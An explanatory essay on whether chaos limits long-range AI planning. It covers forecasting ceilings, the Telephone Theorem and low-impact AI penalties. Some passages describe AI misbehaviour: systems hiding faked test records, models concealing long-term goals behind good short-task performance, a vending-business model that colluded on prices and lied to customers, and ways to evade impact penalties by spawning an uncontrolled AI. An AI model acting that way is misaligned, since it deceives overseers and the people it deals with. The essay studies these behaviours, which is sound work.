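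*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) makes a similar qualification. The statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when particular events are not. In other chaotic systems, the statistics themselves change unpredictably, or the system can settle into one of several long-run patterns depending on how it starts. So a ten-year average is a safe target only if the bread market stays much the same kind of market.

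When the goal is to stay above a threshold, such as solvency, small events matter more if the expected outcome is close to that threshold. If the system expects reserves of £10 million in ten years, give or take £2 million, hardly any single event could bankrupt the chain. If it expects £100,000, give or take £2 million, the chance of insolvency is 48% and almost any event could decide whether the chain stays solvent.

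A system pursuing solvency therefore has reason to build up a margin, but the benefit of increasing it soon runs out. Raising expected reserves from £4 million to £8 million cuts the risk of insolvency from 2.3% to 0.003%, leaving almost no risk to remove. A goal of earning as much as possible has no such stopping point. Neither does the solvency goal if the system treats every tiny reduction in risk as worth pursuing no matter what it must give up.

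### Whether intelligence pays less at long range

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) argue that additional intelligence helps less as the time horizon lengthens. Forecasts get worse with lead time until even the best are no more accurate than a simple rule of thumb, and beyond that point a more intelligent forecaster has no advantage. They argue that sensitivity to initial conditions and the interactions of many people make economies unpredictable in practice, though they do not claim that economies are formally chaotic.

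Barak and Edelman count choosing shares to maximise next week's return as a short-term goal, and maximising a company's value over the next decade as a long-term one. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive assisted by AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. An adviser can explain a plan such as selling at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive might instead follow a plan that makes sense only as an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. Such plans work in chess, but Barak and Edelman expect them to be far less useful in a world full of surprises, so they think the all-AI firm would have little advantage, if any.

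Some people fear that AI systems with long-term goals could take control from people. Barak and Edelman argue that this would require those systems to be much more powerful than people helped by short-term AI systems.

They also expect long-range strategy to be hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose a system earns a reward only after completing a long series of steps, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. About 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only 0.004% get through 1,000, so the system rarely receives any reward to learn from.

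Barak and Edelman's evidence about people is weaker. In Swedish army entrance tests, men who became doctors had an average cognitive score of 7.4. Those who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, though they earned three times as much as the doctors, and mayors averaged 6.2. Barak and Edelman infer that long-range decisions depend less on the kind of ability these tests measure. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) suggests another explanation, that companies may accept lower scores in exchange for other qualities, such as charisma. In that case, chief executives could score lower than doctors even if intelligence helps at every level. The data also don't cover abilities far beyond the human range.

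AI Impacts accepts that unpredictability reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but points out that good rules of thumb are themselves hard to find. It thinks the gap between people and advanced AI may therefore be smaller than expected, but that the argument doesn't show the gap is close to zero.

### Advantages that accumulate

Critics of Barak and Edelman's essay also object that it treats the economy too much like the weather. The weather stays within bounds and its long-run statistics stay the same, so information about its present state eventually stops helping to predict it. Wealth and technology have accumulated for centuries without settling into a fixed range. They must have some physical limit, but if that limit is far off, a planner can gain an advantage and keep building on it.

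For example, suppose two bakery chains start at the same size, and each one's size varies randomly and independently by about 20% a year. One grows two percentage points a year faster on average. The chance that it is the larger chain is 50.4% after a week, 53% after a year, 59% after ten years and 76% after a century. This is because the effect of the faster growth rate increases in proportion to time, while random variation increases only with the square root of time. The better strategy therefore makes more difference over longer periods, although the exact size of either chain becomes harder to predict.

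Barak answers by separating the future into a predictable trend and a chaotic part that is merely noise in the long run. He thinks fairly simple rules capture the trend, and that noise upsets complicated rules more easily. A calculation supports his point about noise. Suppose a planner receives 101 yes-or-no reports, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the right decision depends on whether most of the true answers are yes, the planner gets it right about 80% of the time. If it depends on whether the number of true yeses is odd, the planner gets it right about 50% of the time.

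This is a good reason to doubt elaborate long-range schemes, but it does not show that people already know the best simple rules or apply them as quickly and consistently as an AI system could. The two-point advantage in growth might come from wasting less flour, which requires no foresight about the tenth year. We cannot use chaos theory to determine whether an AI system could keep such an advantage once its rivals copied the method, because that depends on competition.

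### Long-term goals that nobody intended

Another objection is that AI systems might acquire long-term goals even if long-range planning were useless to their owners. Suppose a company trains a system to write software and rewards it for code that appears to work in the first hour. Some versions of the system earn the reward by faking the records. The company discovers this a few weeks later and trains the system not to do it. This may stop the faking, but it may also favour versions that hide it for longer than a few weeks. Each later round of checking could push the system to plan further ahead.

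A system might also acquire a long-term goal by accident during training and perform well on every short task to keep that goal from being trained away. Short tests alone could not distinguish it from a system that cared only about each task.

Barak and Edelman accept that training on short tasks could accidentally produce a long-term goal, but think preventing this would be easier than giving a long-term system the right values. They point out that a language model could make its later words very easy to predict by repeating "blah" endlessly. Models such as GPT-3 did not do this, because their training rewarded each prediction separately.

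The example shows that short-term training does not necessarily produce long-term scheming. But GPT-3 learned to predict text that people had already written, so nothing it did during that training could make later text easier to predict. The software-writing system is rewarded for the results of its own actions, so its earlier actions could make later rewards easier to get.

### AI systems that have run businesses

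Putting AI systems in charge of small businesses tests whether they can pursue a goal for months. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. The best models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for instance because it forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule. That year, Anthropic also let its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money.

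These failures had little to do with chaos, since keeping track of an order requires no long-range forecast, so they are poor evidence for a permanent limit on AI planning. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had the best result to date in a version that lasts a simulated year. The model had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its final bank balance, and it also colluded with competitors on prices and lied to suppliers and customers.

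The model's influence spread beyond its own machine, as expected from the argument about distant goals. But fixing prices and withholding refunds raise profits within days, so a goal for next week might have led to the same behaviour. A direct test would give one model the same business with goals set for different times, some near and some distant, and compare how much it tried to learn about and influence things outside the business. Even a simulated year would leave out most of what makes the tenth year of a real bakery chain hard to foresee, such as new laws, new technologies and wars.

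### Ceilings on prediction

Heninger and Johnson argue more generally that some tasks have a ceiling on performance that no amount of intelligence can raise. AI Impacts illustrates this with three games. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligent player could do no better. Computers have far surpassed people at chess. In pinball, neither people nor computers can plan their next move if the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers.

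AI Impacts applies this to stories in which an AI system says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends in the catastrophe the system planned. Such a plan would at some point depend on a chaotic process that no one can predict. The same reasoning rules out a plan to ruin a rival bakery in ten years by delaying one van today.

Chaos may also make people partly unpredictable. According to AI Impacts, chaos in networks of neurons typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second, so even an excellent simulation of someone's brain would soon diverge from the real brain. This would make it harder to manipulate people by testing remarks on simulated copies of them. But Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that nobody knows how far chaos in neurons affects the behaviour of the whole brain. Much behaviour is predictable anyway. For example, a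 baker can be fairly sure that a regular customer will buy bread tomorrow, even without knowing what the customer will say.

Critics reply that if planning requires prediction and chaos is everywhere, people should not be able to plan either, yet they build bridges, run companies and fly to the Moon. To show that an AI system could not plan much better than people, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities, and that no plan could avoid or control the unpredictable parts.

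This reply refutes the claim that chaos would prevent AI systems from outplanning people, but not Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim that some predictions are impossible for anyone. They themselves say that intelligence remains useful. Limits on prediction also do not always limit performance. AI Impacts notes that a machine could beat a person at pinball by reacting faster, or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board.

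### What remains informative in a box of gas

If most details of the present lose their value for prediction over time, a planner with a distant goal may need to track fewer of them than a planner with a nearer one. In *The Telephone Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) describes mathematically which information lasts, and compares the world to the children's game in which each player whispers a message to the next.

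Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the version that the nth player hears. Each player knows the original only through the previous player's version, so information about it can never increase along the line:

I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ),

where I measures how much one message reveals about another. Since information cannot fall below zero, it must approach some limit. Near that limit, almost nothing more can be lost at each step. Any information that lasts indefinitely must therefore pass from player to player almost perfectly.

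If the message is a single yes or no and each player gets it wrong 1% of the time, the final version matches the original 57% of the time after 100 players and almost exactly 50% of the time after 500. But if every player repeats the number of words correctly, the word count stays the same however many players there are, even if the words change.

In a sealed box of gas, each successive "message" is the state of all the molecules at a later time. Collisions rapidly amplify any uncertainty in the molecules' positions and velocities, but the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same. Someone predicting the distant future of the gas can therefore ignore nearly everything except these three numbers, which determine the temperature and pressure.

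The result depends on some noise or imprecision. In a perfectly deterministic gas, the complete state at one time would retain all the information about the earlier complete state, but no one could measure it finely enough to use that information. For the noise, Wentworth relies on chaos amplifying quantum uncertainty.

Information can also survive noisy copying if there are enough copies. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two to match each of those, and so on, with each cut adding a small random error of typical size σ. The error in any one string grows with the number of rounds. But the average length after many rounds differs from the original by only about σ, because later rounds involve more strings, so their errors largely cancel in the average. Similarly, a fact about a business can last if contracts, databases and many people's memories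 all record it.

A reviewer of the post raised several limitations of the theorem. It gives no method for finding the lasting quantities in a complicated system. It concerns what successive messages reveal about one fixed original, so it does not show that the same short summary is enough to predict everything far away. The proof applies only where the loss of information has stopped completely, so it does not cover slow, continuing loss. The theorem also gives no time scale, so it does not guarantee that ten years is long enough for the other details of an economy to stop mattering.

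A bakery chain is also open to outside influences, since money, people and goods constantly enter and leave it, and laws can change what its contracts are worth. Still, some facts about it last much longer than others. A fixed-rate loan determines a payment due in ten years, and a long lease determines where a shop will be. An AI system planning for the tenth year could reasonably track a few hundred such facts instead of millions of daily details.

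Needing less information does not make the system's goal narrower. The things that last, such as land, money, laws and large organisations, are also the ones through which an act today can have a foreseeable effect in ten years. A system that ignored short-lived events such as parties and deliveries could still have good reason to acquire property or influence legislation.

### Limiting an AI system to small effects

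Some researchers have tried to prevent this by designing AI systems that pursue a goal while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. In Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, such a system maximises

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R is a penalty for affecting the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. To calculate R, the system compares the world in which it is switched on with one in which it never was.

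Sensitivity to initial conditions makes this comparison difficult. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) observe that lifting a finger could alter the weather, which could delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. If such effects counted, every choice would have an enormous impact, including doing nothing. They conclude that a measure of impact should count only effects that are at least somewhat predictable.

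Armstrong and Levinstein reach the same conclusion with the example of an AI system that makes breakfast for an undecided voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly as a result, and Alice wins by that one vote. They argue that this should still count as low impact, because all sorts of minor events could have changed the result of such a close election. The impact depends on how much the breakfast changed the probabilities beforehand.

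Suppose a million other people each vote for Alice or Bob as if by tossing a coin. The chance that they tie exactly, leaving one voter to decide the election, is about 0.08%. If eating apricots for breakfast makes that voter ten percentage points more likely to choose Alice, it raises Alice's chance of winning by only 0.008 percentage points. If the system has no idea which way apricots will sway the voter, the breakfast does not change its estimate of Alice's chance.

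Armstrong and Levinstein suggest applying this to the whole world by describing it with billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The system would estimate how much its presence changes their probabilities. Its presence might move a storm two years from now to a different day, but the penalty is zero if the forecast probability of a storm on each day stays the same. An attempt to take over the stock exchange would clearly change the probabilities.

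Armstrong and Levinstein's proposed formula can give a very small value even when an AI system completely controls something. It takes the largest change in the probability of any one complete description of the world, and a description that covers billions of quantities is extremely unlikely. Ten fair coins, for example, have 1,024 possible results. If an AI system forces the first coin to land heads, the probability of each result changes by only 1/1,024, although the system has entirely determined one coin. Comparing each quantity separately reveals the change, because the first coin's chance of landing heads rises from 50% to 100%. They say that other versions of the formula could work.

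The quantities also have to reflect what people care about. Naiff and Goel describe an AI system that realises it has slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone would be a trivial change by comparison if measured by the mass displaced. The example is less convincing as a prediction, because errors in the inner planets' orbits grow too fast for anyone to calculate specific deviations that far ahead. Counting only predictable effects would remove most of this problem, but a measure based on mass would still give mountains more weight than people.

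Counting only foreseeable effects has its own problems. The system estimates the penalty itself, so it could miss harm that a better forecaster would have foreseen, and a poorly designed system might lower its penalty by making its own forecasts worse. Small effects can also add up. If 100,000 AI systems each serve one breakfast like the one in the example, they shift about 10,000 votes to Alice. Chance normally moves the total by only about 500 votes, so the systems together make her victory practically certain. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this problem and suggest making each system indifferent to what the others do, but they call this a patch.

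Later proposals measure how an act changes what the system could achieve, which avoids having to list its distant consequences. One of those that Naiff and Goel review, attainable utility, uses a set of test goals unrelated to the task. Let Qᵢ be how well the system could achieve test goal i if it tried. The impact of an act is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(act) − Qᵢ(do nothing)| / Σᵢ |Qᵢ(do nothing)|.

Suppose the bakery system could score 10, 20 and 30 on three such goals if it did nothing, and 12, 25 and 33 if it bought a rival chain. The changes add up to 10 and the original scores to 60, so the purchase has an impact of 10/60, or about 0.17. Delaying a van by a minute would barely change any of the three scores.

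This measure directly penalises acquiring money and power, which are among the few things that can foreseeably help with a goal ten years away. But it counts only the system's own abilities, so, as Naiff and Goel explain, a system could avoid the penalty by creating a second AI that it does not control and letting that one acquire the power.
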